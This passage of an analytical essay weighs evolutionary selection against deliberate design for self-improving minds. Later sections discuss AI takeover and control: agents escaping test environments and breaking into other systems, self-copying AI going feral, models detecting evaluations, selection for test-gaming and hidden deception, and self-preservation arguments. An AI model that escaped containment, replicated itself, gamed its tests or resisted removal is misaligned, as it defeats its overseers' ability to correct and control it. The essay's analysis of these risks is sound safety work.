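Fidalgo and Ye also tested rules that require some facts to be true and others to be false. Selection nearly always succeeded, except with ten bits, where it succeeded in only 80 per cent of runs. They attribute the lower rate to plateaus, which are large groups of neighbouring variants with equal fitness. But the larger problems may have been too easy. A rule with ten requirements is satisfied in about one in 1,000 situations, so a variant that always answers no scores 0.998, above the pass mark of 0.95. With only five requirements, which would be typical for ten bits, the same variant scores 0.94 and fails.

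Valiant accepts that parities may look unnatural in biology, and says the theory predicts this, since evolution could not have relied on them. Engineers do use them, for example to detect errors in computer memory.

Valiant also describes "evolvable target pursuit", in which selection builds rules that it could not find in one step. The environment rewards one evolvable rule after another, and each new rule builds on those before it. Even a parity could evolve this way if the environment first rewarded the parity of one bit in the subset, then the parity of two, and so on. Each stage would require trying at most 50 additions to the current variant, so a subset of 25 bits would take at most 1,250 trials. But something has to supply the stages in the right order, and a designer who knew the right stages would already know the answer. In biology, Valiant attributes this sequence to luck in how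 the environment combines with what has already evolved.

In practice, a mind that tests variants of itself needs to see more than their total scores to have much advantage over selection. When a variant attempts 1,000 theorems, the mind can see which proofs failed and at which line. If the only result is how much money a variant earned in a year, the mind has little more information than selection uses.

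### Evolving programs

*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010), compares selection and design in a toy world where the organisms are programs. Each program prints one whole number, and programs that print larger numbers are fitter. Only one organism exists at a time, and a fitter mutant replaces it. The goal is to reach the largest number that any program of at most $N$ bits can print. This number grows faster with $N$ than any function a computer could calculate, so the organisms never run out of room for improvement.

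Chaitin estimates how many mutations each approach has to try, leaving out constant factors:

| Program size $N$ | Design: about $N$ | Cumulative selection: about $N^2$ | Exhaustive search: about $2^N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | $10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $10^{301}$ |

His designer uses Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Anyone who knew its first $N$ binary digits could work out which programs of up to $N$ bits stop, run them, and see which prints the largest number. So an organism that contains a better lower estimate of Ω can print a larger number. The designer tries to raise the estimate by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on. If a mutation pushes the estimate above Ω, the mutant never stops, and the designer discards it.

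Suppose Ω were 0.7. The first mutation would raise the estimate from 0 to 0.5 and succeed. The second would try to raise it to 0.75 and fail. The next two would raise it to 0.625 and then 0.6875, and both would succeed. After four trials the designer would know that Ω lies between 0.6875 and 0.75. Programmers use the same halving strategy to find the change that broke a program. Even Chaitin's "intelligent design" therefore proceeds by trial and error, since the designer knows which mutation to try next but not whether it will work.

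Selection uses the same mutations, but they arrive in random order. Each mutation is a program, and an $n$-bit mutation has probability $2^{-n}$. The mutation that adds $2^{-k}$ has to specify $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, so it occurs about once in $k$ trials. Waiting for each of the first $N$ mutations in turn takes about $1+2+\dots+N$ trials, or roughly $N^2/2$.

More careful estimates are slightly higher. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives $N^2(\log N)^2$, and *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) puts the figure between $N^2$ and $N^3$. Chaitin adds that nobody has proved that random mutation must be slower than design.

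On these figures, selection needs far fewer trials than exhaustive search but about $N$ times as many as design. That factor might not matter if a trial took a microsecond, but it would if a trial took a year. The model also favours selection, because its mutations already have a strong and useful bias towards simple changes. A mutation can be any program, with shorter ones more likely. Chaitin showed that progress accumulates with such mutations, but could not show this for mutations that changed only a few adjacent bits of the program.

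The model also depends on an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. Without it, neither selection nor the designer could safely discard a mutant that was still running, because it might be about to print an enormous number. No computer can solve the halting problem, so Chaitin's results don't describe anything that could happen. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* cites a later proof by Felipe Abrahão that selection progresses at the same rate if programs have only limited time to run, in which case a tester can wait for the deadline instead of using an oracle.

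### Designs that nobody planned

The case for selection is stronger where nobody has a useful theory of how the variants behave. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram (2024) experimented with cellular automata like rule 30, but with three colours instead of two. Each rule has 26 entries that can vary, so there are about 2.5 trillion rules. He measured a rule's fitness by how long the pattern from a single coloured square lasts before it dies out, and counted patterns that never die out as failures.

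He started with a rule under which every pattern dies immediately, then changed one entry at a time at random. He kept a change if the pattern lasted at least as long as before. In almost every sequence of mutations, the patterns eventually became intricate and long-lived, some lasting 107, 162 or 723 steps. Progress stopped for long periods, but in 100 separate sequences selection did not seem to get permanently stuck.

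Changes that made no difference to fitness were essential. In one of the evolved rules, the pattern never used 8 of the 26 entries, so $3^8 = 6{,}561$ different rules produced the same pattern. Selection could move between these rules until one more change improved fitness. Fidalgo and Ye saw a similar effect with rules that test whether at least half the bits are 1. With 50 bits, selection succeeded in 60 per cent of runs. When they allowed only changes that raised fitness, it never succeeded with 20 bits or more.

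Wolfram also compared selection with exhaustive search in a smaller family of 524,288 two-colour rules with left-right symmetry. Of these rules, 77,624 give patterns that eventually die out, but they produce only 77 different patterns. Selection could reach all but two of these patterns, because reaching those two would have required passing through a rule with lower fitness.

In one case, selection took 169 mutations to reach a pattern that was only nine mutations away by the shortest route. Many of the 169 cancelled each other out. A planner could have taken the shorter route, but Wolfram found it only by using a complete map of the acceptable mutations. Without a map, selection's indirect route may take less work than making one.

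Wolfram argues that the patterns are intricate because no simpler ones last as long, not because of accidents in their evolution. In an exhaustive search of about two billion two-colour rules, every pattern that lasted more than 100 steps was elaborate, which supports his argument. If he is right, a designer who wanted a long-lived pattern from such a small set of rules would have to produce something just as strange. Leitl's word-recognition circuit may have been odd for a similar reason.

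The experiment did not include a designer, so it does not show that selection is better than reasoning. Wolfram says that some of the long-lived patterns look as if someone could have designed them, while others seem to die out by coincidence. A reasoner might find the first kind by studying how patterns grow and shrink, but it would probably have to run many rules to find the second kind. It could use mutation and selection for that search, because testing a rule only takes a computation.

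Selection can also fail by rewarding apparent progress. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved simulated robots to find their way through two mazes. When they selected the robots that ended up closest to the exit, the population got stuck in dead ends near it. They then ignored the exit and selected robots that ended up somewhere new, a method they called "novelty search". In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when they selected for closeness to the exit.

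Stanley also draws on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One visitor bred a picture of a car from one of an alien's face, after the eyes had turned into wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the face.

A planner could miss a stepping stone like this, because its value depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. Planners who judge every step by how close it seems to a distant goal are likely to miss many of them. But both searches in the maze were forms of selection, and neither used reasoning. A planner with a map would have found the exit immediately. One without a map could have explored the corridors systematically and recorded where it had been, which is a deliberate version of novelty search. Novelty also helps only when there are fairly few different things to try, and in the parity problem each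 of the $10^{15}$ subsets would count as new.

### What nobody can forecast about evolution

According to several theorems, some features of open-ended evolution, which can keep producing new forms indefinitely, are uncomputable. These results may seem to show that selection can produce forms that no designer could.

Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an Inherent Limit*, asks whether we could use a perfect model of influenza to determine if the 1918 strain will ever cause another pandemic. The model would compute the exact genetic make-up of the virus population in each generation from that of the previous generation. If there were only finitely many possible populations, we could run the model until it began to repeat itself and check whether the strain had appeared. But even the smallest of the virus's eight genome segments has about $4^{800}$ possible versions,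 so Day treats the number of possible populations as infinite. Running the model would then eventually show the strain's return if it is going to happen, but if it isn't, we might run the model forever without finding that out.

Day proves that a computer can answer all such questions if and only if evolution is "progressive", meaning that a computable rule can give every possible population its own number so that the number rises in every generation. We then only need to run the model until the number passes that of the 1918 population, because if the strain hasn't appeared by then, it never will.

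Day's proof of the converse shows that evolution can count as "progressive" even if nothing about the virus improves. Suppose a computer can already determine which populations will occur. It can then assign the even numbers to those populations in the order in which they appear, and the odd numbers to all the others. The numbers then rise by definition as the virus evolves. Day accepts that this quantity may have no obvious biological meaning, and suggests that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progress.

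Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, study systems that keep adapting to a changing environment. They count a system as adapted at a given time if a short program could compute a description of the environment from the system's state. Their complexity measures give low scores to random strings, and they call open-ended evolution "strong" if complexity keeps growing without large drops. Their main theorem is that no algorithm can list the times at which a system with strong open-ended evolution is adapted, and any algorithm can get only finitely many of them right.

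This is because an algorithm for finding the adapted times would also provide a short description of the adapted states. Given the number 1,000, for example, it would find the thousandth adapted time, and running the system up to that time would produce the state. All the structure in that description comes from one fixed algorithm, so the complexity of the states would have to keep falling back to a low level. Complexity can grow without large drops only if no such algorithm exists.

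It is unclear whether anything in the world evolves in this strong sense. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues offer as an example a version of Chaitin's model, which no computer can run because it needs the oracle. They argue that the biosphere may be similar, because we can see that a species has died out but not that it will survive forever.

These theorems rule out a designer who could forecast everything that evolution will ever do. But a process can be impossible to forecast and still produce nothing useful, so the theorems don't establish whether the results would be any good. They also give no reason to prefer selection to design, because Day's proof applies to any process in which a computable rule turns one state into the next. If a mind improved itself by calculation alone and never repeated a design, the same limit would apply to predicting which designs it would never reach.

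Day stresses that short-term and local predictions remain possible. Designers mostly need predictions of this kind. For example, someone choosing between two programs for running a power station might want to know which will waste less fuel over the next 20 years. That question covers a fixed period, and neither theorem prevents anyone from answering it.

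## When testing variants becomes selection among them

A power company could evolve a thousand versions of its control program on a computer, install the best one and delete the rest. It would have used selection and still be in charge of its power station. The argument against design claims, more alarmingly, that if a mind tested variants of itself, evolution would shape that mind much as it shaped bacteria and lions. This claim treats all testing and discarding of variants as one kind of process.

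### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell made the best-known case for this view in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Evolution works this way and, according to Campbell, so does a person solving a puzzle or a science replacing its theories.

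A search can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. He counted a ship's radar sweep as blind, even though it scans the horizon in strict order, because the beam's direction does not depend on where other ships are.

Most learning is much faster than evolution, and Campbell explained this by saying that inner selectors stand in for outer ones. For example, animals inherit a taste for sweetness, and sweet things in the wild usually contain energy, so an animal can select food by taste instead of by starving on the wrong foods. Similarly, sight saves it from bumping into things, and thinking can save it from having to move at all. Campbell held that earlier blind trials had produced each of these substitutes, and that each still worked by blind trials of its own. A substitute can also be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

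Popper had a similar view of science. He compared an amoeba, which may die of a mistaken expectation about its surroundings, with Einstein, who could write his theory down, look for faults and reject it if he found any. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites Popper for the idea that scientific knowledge grows by a process with the same structure as natural selection, and concludes that evolution is as creative in computers as in living things. But Popper's comparison also helps the defender of design, because it suggests that a mind can reject many hypotheses without any minds being discarded.

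### Whether an informed guess is blind

An engineer's first sketch of a bridge is not blind in Campbell's sense, because engineers are far more likely to think of bridges that would stand than of bridges that would fall. Psychologists have argued about this for more than half a century. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that both sides failed to define their terms. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability $p$ that it occurs to the thinker, its usefulness $u$, and the thinker's advance knowledge $v$ of how useful it is. Its "sightedness" and creativity are then

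$$s = p\,u\,v, \qquad c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v).$$

A standard beam that any engineer would think of and trust, with $p = 0.9$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.9$, has a sightedness of 0.81 and a creativity of 0.01. An equally useful idea with $p$ and $v$ of 0.1 has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81. A useless idea scores zero on both. *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015) concludes that creative solutions cannot be sighted, and that blind ones range from the least creative to the most. This follows from the definitions, which count an idea as highly creative only if its author did not know that it would work. The conclusion leaves open how many of the improvements a civilization wants are creative in that sense.

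Gabora (2013) objects to Campbell's theory for a different reason, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch affected the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so he was not selecting among members of one generation. A changing standard alone does not rule out selection, since selection still acts on beavers even though their dams change the conditions in which their offspring will live. But beavers of the same generation compete with one another, whereas a sketch does not normally compete with the one it grew out of.

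*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines natural selection broadly enough to cover things that never reproduce, such as the components of a network of chemical reactions that sustain one another. A component counts as fit if its interactions with its surroundings help make components like it more common. Revising a sketch might count as selection under this definition, but we could then infer very little about what a process will produce from calling it selection.

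Campbell replied to the objection about informed guesses that the engineer's knowledge of steel came from earlier trials, and that the engineer is guessing blindly wherever the new bridge goes beyond that knowledge. Both points are fair, but someone who inherits the results of old trials doesn't have to repeat them, and the amount of blind guessing varies greatly between, for example, a bridge and a drug.

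His further claim that every shortcut still contains blind trials looks wrong for at least one learner, the one that identifies a parity by switching on one bit at a time. It never proposes a wrong subset. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, but the learner does not generate rival candidates or copy any of them.

A weaker version of Campbell's thesis survives. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) argues that an agent often has several alternatives that look equally good now and cannot tell which will be most useful later. In that case, variation and selection are the natural solution.

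### From marginal to paradigm cases

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replaced the question of whether a process is Darwinian with the question of how Darwinian it is. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a book from 2009, he defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and he places such populations on a spectrum from marginal cases to paradigm cases. Their position depends on several features, including:

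- how faithfully offspring resemble their parents
- how much the members vary
- how far one member's success at reproducing reduces the success of others
- whether a small change in a member usually makes only a small change in its fitness
- how far success depends on a member's own characteristics rather than on accidents such as lightning.

Two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, but they rank low on the third feature, competition over reproduction, because neither takes food from the other. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that such competition is a core attribute of paradigm cases. *The Selfish Machine* lists other marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without producing new variation.

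Ten theories that a physicist is comparing are a marginal case on Godfrey-Smith's scale too. They have no offspring unless the physicist writes some, and changing one sign in an equation can ruin it. A population of minds that copied themselves with small changes and competed for computing power would be close to a paradigm case. Both cases involve testing variants and keeping the better ones, so we can't infer where a mind will fall on the scale from the fact that it must do this.

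### Selfish machines and breeders

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will move towards the dangerous end of the scale. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies may make it a dominant force in AI development. By selfishness he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His examples include a liver fluke that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

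Suppose one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so Hendrycks expects them to generally do better and other companies to copy them. Appearing useful can help a system spread even if it isn't useful. He also thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. It starts from Lewontin's broad conditions, but the expectation of selfishness comes from selection that nobody guides. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders who wanted meek and obedient dogs got them. Boudry and Friederich would expect the results that Hendrycks fears only if AI systems "went feral"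 by copying themselves without human supervision. They add that a domesticated system need not be safe, because some breeders want vicious dogs and some armies will want lethal machines.

Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding in an appendix, where he argues that people who select AI systems to keep up with their competitors have little real choice, so nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't understand how it works. But breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

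Competition may force a company to choose a ruthless program over a scrupulous one, as Hendrycks says, but the company still makes the choice and can stop making copies. Hendrycks describes pressure on the breeder's criterion, while Boudry and Friederich describe control over reproduction. A civilization could lose control of the criterion and still control reproduction. If it were a singleton, with no rivals, much of the pressure would disappear. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which natural selection depends.

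The 2026 paper on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the dispute. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that they consider the comparison with farm animals misleading. Breeders selected cattle for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals.

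In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because skill at chess is useful only for chess. An agent that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at finding faults in the software that contains it. A reader commenting on a later essay by Boudry mentions an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

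Müller and his co-authors also object that AI often has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that dogs had thousands of breeders too. He thinks that many different criteria make it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. This is a good argument about traits that only some breeders want, but it does not apply to a trait that helps a variant under every breeder's criterion, such as skill at passing tests.

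### Four arrangements

A mind that wanted to improve itself could run its trials in at least four ways, which differ in how much control it keeps.

| What varies | Who sets the criterion? | Who controls copying? | Can losers resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses in one mind | The mind | The mind | No |
| Simulated prototypes | The designer | The designer | No, if the simulation cannot affect anything outside it |
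| Contained working prototypes | The designer, by choosing a test | The designer, while the containment holds | Perhaps, by behaving differently under test or by escaping |
| Self-copying minds | Nobody; whatever spreads is what remains | Each mind | Yes |

Control is not quite complete even over hypotheses. Boudry and Friederich point out that superstitions and catchy tunes can spread without benefiting the people who pick them up. But people can examine and reject such ideas, which have no means of resisting.

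The second arrangement suits bridges and machines, but it gives less protection when the prototype is a program, because an exact simulation of a program is that program running. A simulated mind is therefore a working prototype, and its safety depends on how well it is contained.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving AI coding agents that Boudry discusses, is an example of contained prototypes. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on tasks such as fixing bugs. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tasks and can delete any agent, but Müller and his co-authors think it is edging towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry seems right on the table's three questions, because an agent's scores affect whether it gets copied but the agents do not control the copying.

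Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, shows how different the fourth arrangement is. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and allowed errors in the copying. Soon parasites appeared, programs of only 45 instructions that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Ray had not asked for them, and they spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy. He could switch the whole world off, since its programs could not leave the simulated computer they ran on, but he did not choose which programs spread inside it.

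A mind that needs to test variants may therefore end up with any of the first three arrangements. None of the limits on foresight requires it to hand over control of copying as well. To conclude that autonomous selection is unavoidable, someone would have to show that contained prototypes tend to turn into self-copying minds.

### Selection for test scores

A breeder with complete control of copying can still breed the wrong thing. Harris derives a formula, the Price equation, that shows why. Let $z$ be any trait, $f$ the number of copies a variant leaves, and $\bar z$ and $\bar f$ their averages. If copying is exact, the average of the trait changes in one generation by

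$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar f},$$

where the covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. A trait can therefore spread without the breeder wanting it or even knowing about it. If the breeder copies the variants with the highest test scores, anything that raises the score will spread.

Suppose a mind tests 1,000 variants of itself, and the test's errors vary as much as the variants' true quality, as with the 1,000 simulated materials. On average, only half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.6$ above average, but its true quality is only about 2.3 above. Testing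 a million variants would raise the winner's score to about 6.9 and its true quality to about 3.4.

If the error is due to luck, a repeat test will reveal it. The winner will score about 2.3 the second time, because its good luck will not recur. Averaging nine tests of each variant would produce a winner whose true value is about 3.1 above average.

But the error may instead be a lasting feature of the variant, such as a knack for guessing what the examiners want. The winner will score 4.6 every time, and its copies will inherit the knack. If the mind made 1,000 altered copies of each winner, with the same spread of quality and knack as before, and selected again, after ten rounds it would measure an improvement of 46, of which 23 was real.

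Selecting variants by test score can also lower their quality. Suppose each variant has ten hours to learn. An hour of real study adds one point to both its quality and its score, while an hour spent on test tricks adds three points to its score and none to its quality. The top score is 30, which a variant reaches only by spending all ten hours on test tricks and learning nothing useful.

Sycophancy is an everyday example. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people need not fear domination by AI, because they select AI systems for usefulness, and that flattery is the more likely result. It warns that chatbots will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. If so, users who wanted help have been selecting for what pleased them, much as an animal with a sweet tooth might choose saccharin.

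Harris recommends copying systems according to objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, because human judges can be fooled. That would work well for proving theorems, but selecting for honesty this way would first require an objective test of honesty. Harris also shows that if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do, catastrophes remain possible even after selection has raised fitness to its maximum.

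Tests of behaviour can also miss rare failures. A variant that fails three times in 1,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but would fail about 3,000 times over a million uses. A variant that can tell a test from real use is a greater worry than one that passes by luck. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

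Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims until selection was over. They answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. For the process to be Darwinian, deception would also have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. They don't deny that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

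Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that today's language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. A language model, once deployed, gets no similar benefit from misleading someone.

These answers work against the claim that breeding would create selfish aims out of nothing, but they do not address selection for test scores, which requires no aims. In Asian rice fields, barnyard grass came to look like young rice because farmers weeded by eye and pulled up the plants that looked different. Their weeding made the weed harder to spot. If developers discard the models they catch misbehaving and build on the rest, then which models they build on depends on which ones they fail to catch. Boudry says that laboratories respond to deception by retraining their models, which helps with the deception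 they detect.

### How control could slip

Rana and Singh propose five checks for whether a system could become what they call a lineage: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist, whether it has ways of producing such changes, whether some pressure favours certain versions, and whether it can reach outside resources such as rented computers. They cite a recent agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory as it works. This agent produces lasting changes, but by itself it is not yet a population. To prevent that next step, they would require developers to record each version's ancestry, make every version revocable, and forbid agents to acquire computing power on their own.

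The breeder might also give control away. Hendrycks expects companies to check their AI systems carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money. Later they might depend on the systems too much to switch them off. A civilization of artificial minds could give up control in a similar way if it let promising variants decide how many copies of themselves to run, to save the trouble of deciding centrally. Variants inclined to run more copies would then become more common.

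The other possibility is that AI systems escape. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security weaknesses to break into machines and copy themselves there. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. For that, the copies would also have to differ in ways that affected how well they spread, and pass those differences on.

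If AI systems that can copy themselves escaped human control, attempts to remove them could make matters worse. Suppose a million copies are at large, of which 1,000 are good at hiding, and each clean-up deletes 90 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the good hiders. After four clean-ups, about 760 copies remain, and 87 per cent of them are good hiders. If they can still reproduce, they will rebuild the population from these survivors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to how antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and say that human control over the reproduction of AI must therefore be complete.

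Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, which have never infected every computer. One of his readers adds that feral dogs are still much friendlier than wolves, because people bred their ancestors. This may be somewhat reassuring for the first few generations, but AI systems that could redesign their own offspring might lose their ancestors' habits much faster than feral dogs do.

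People also disagree about whether the losing variants in a contained test would try to resist. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of unguided selection. Others think any sufficiently intelligent system with a goal would try to keep existing in order to achieve it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and replies that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If Russell is right, a contained prototype could have a reason to escape without any evolutionary history.

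Boudry and Friederich end by asking why superintelligent machines would submit to blind evolution when they could direct their own development. The machines presumably would not want to, but they could still fail to control variants that are as clever as they are and have learned to pass their tests.

### Testing parts instead of whole minds

A mind can reduce this danger by testing new parts rather than whole new minds. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) distinguishes selection among complete systems from variation and selection inside a single system. A growing brain, for example, produces more connections than it needs and keeps those that prove useful, so a connection can fail without the animal dying. The paper argues that adapting this way also helps a system cope with new circumstances without losing what worked in old ones, and it gives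 a computational example of an AI system that keeps learning without destroying its earlier knowledge.

An artificial mind could test a new theorem-proving module in the same way. The module would propose proofs, a proof checker would mark them, and the rest of the mind would decide whether to install it. A module that only writes proofs cannot control how many copies of it the mind makes, and it cannot resist removal.

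Parts do sometimes escape control. The cells of a body normally divide only in response to chemical signals, but a cancer cell divides without them, and its descendants compete with the rest of the body. Animals pass on only the genes in their eggs and sperm, so nearly all cancers die with the animal. A designer could similarly build every new mind from a protected master copy, never from one already in use.

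Some properties belong only to the whole system. Two modules that work well separately may interfere with each other, and testing a memory module will not show whether a mind that uses it will remain honest for a century. A change to a mind's aims or judgement would therefore still require testing the complete mind, which might well understand that it was being tested.

Even that test does not require a population. The existing mind could build one altered version, watch it for as long as it liked while keeping sole control of copying, and then accept or reject it. Testing one version instead of 1,000 would give the mind 999 fewer chances to choose a variant for its skill at passing the test.

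## Whether a single planner can correct its own errors

A mind can build an altered version of itself, watch it, and then accept or reject it, but it still judges that version by its own criteria. Suppose it wants honest successors but measures honesty by how often a version agrees with it. It will reject the versions that notice its mistakes, and its tests will show steady progress. Complete control over copying would not help, because the criterion itself is wrong. Defenders of competition conclude that a mind needs rivals it does not control, which can succeed even when the mind would judge them failures.

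### What competition finds out

The best-known version of this case is about economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place rather than science, and that almost everyone has some that nobody else has. A lorry driver may know, for example, which depot is quiet on Thursdays. A planner who works from statistics cannot take account of such facts directly, and would have to leave the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot".

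Hayek went further in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture that appeared in English in 2002. He argued that competition is a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. A race would be pointless if everyone knew who would win, and competition between firms would be wasteful if a planner already knew which goods were worth making and how to make them most cheaply. Part of what people know is how to spot an opportunity, a skill they cannot write down for a government office and can use only when prices show them where to look.

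Suppose nobody in a town knows whether people would pay extra for rye bread. One baker tries selling it at a higher price and sells out by nine every morning, so the other baker starts making it too. The second baker has corrected a mistake without going bankrupt. Hayek compares this kind of adjustment to negative feedback, in which a system responds to an error by reducing it.

Hayek conceded that an economy could produce more if somebody could gather all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire and enter it into a computer. He considered this an unfair standard because nobody knew how to meet it. An artificial mind might come closer, since it could put a copy of itself in every depot and bakery and combine what the copies learned. It could also find out who wanted rye bread by offering it for sale, without needing a rival planner. But combining what the copies know would not reveal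 what none of them had thought to look for, and a rival with different ideas might look for it.

Hayek also argues that nobody can measure the merits of competition in the cases where it is useful. To know how many facts competition had missed, an observer would have to know those facts already. The only available evidence comes from comparing societies that use competition with those that don't, and Hayek thought history clearly showed that the competitive ones discover more. Bostrom's singleton would have no other society to compare itself with.

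### A firm and its market

Firms that compete with each other also do a great deal of planning internally. In the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why markets are still necessary when companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. Branwen answers that a fast inner process does the planning, and a slow outer process eliminates planners that go wrong.

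A chain of bakeries illustrates the two loops. Every evening, its planners compare the day's sales with their forecast and change the next day's orders. This inner loop is fast and uses detailed evidence, since the planners can see which loaf sold badly in which shop. But they judge their success by a number that somebody chose, such as how many customers they serve. Suppose a loaf costs $2 to make, and 1,000 customers a day buy one for $2.50, for a profit of $500. The planners cut the price to $1.90, and 1,500 customers come. Their measure of success has risen by half, but the chain now loses $150 a day.

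The outer loop is the market. If the chain has $55,000 in the bank, it can continue for about a year before it goes bankrupt and its customers move to other bakeries. The bankruptcy provides only one bit of information, that the firm failed, about what may have been millions of decisions, from the price of bread to the choice of accountant. Good decisions become more common among surviving firms only after many firms have failed.

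Learning from outcomes alone takes many attempts. Branwen cites an evolutionary method that learned video games from final scores and needed three to ten times as much play as a method that also adjusted individual decisions. On a simple balancing task, a program that built a model of the task and planned with it needed as few as ten attempts, while standard learning methods can struggle to succeed in 10,000. However, the modelling program was too slow for much harder problems.

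DeepMind combined the two loops to train agents for a capture-the-flag video game. The agents did most of their learning in the inner loop, from points they received during each match for events such as taking a flag. An agent could collect plenty of points while its team lost, so after each set of matches the outer loop replaced the weaker agents in a population of 30 with altered copies of better ones. The alterations included changes to how many points an agent received for each event, which changed what it was trying to achieve.

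DeepMind ran both loops and chose winning as the outer criterion, so this was controlled selection. A single planner could do the same whenever it had a trustworthy criterion. It might also benefit from an outer loop that had already finished. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that neural networks shaped by simulated natural selection alone performed about as well as ordinary ones, but then needed little further training to reach optimal performance.

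Branwen admits that the market is a weak example of evolution because firms cannot copy themselves. A successful company that sets up a new one may fail to pass on whatever made it successful. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, market selection is closer to subset selection than to generative selection, and Branwen expects it to maintain standards or improve them modestly. Firms made mostly of software could copy themselves exactly and might evolve much faster.

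The owner of the bakeries could also have discovered the loss by reading the accounts. Profit would then have been part of the inner loop, and finding the mistake would not have taken a bankruptcy. Branwen agrees that better planning can and should reduce reliance on the outer loop, but not eliminate it while the planner's own measures can lead away from the real goal.

### What survival does not correct

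Branwen calls the outer loop the "ground truth", which suits a firm whose owners want profit. But the outer loop corrects only errors that affect survival, so a bakery that saves money by polluting a river may outlast one that doesn't.

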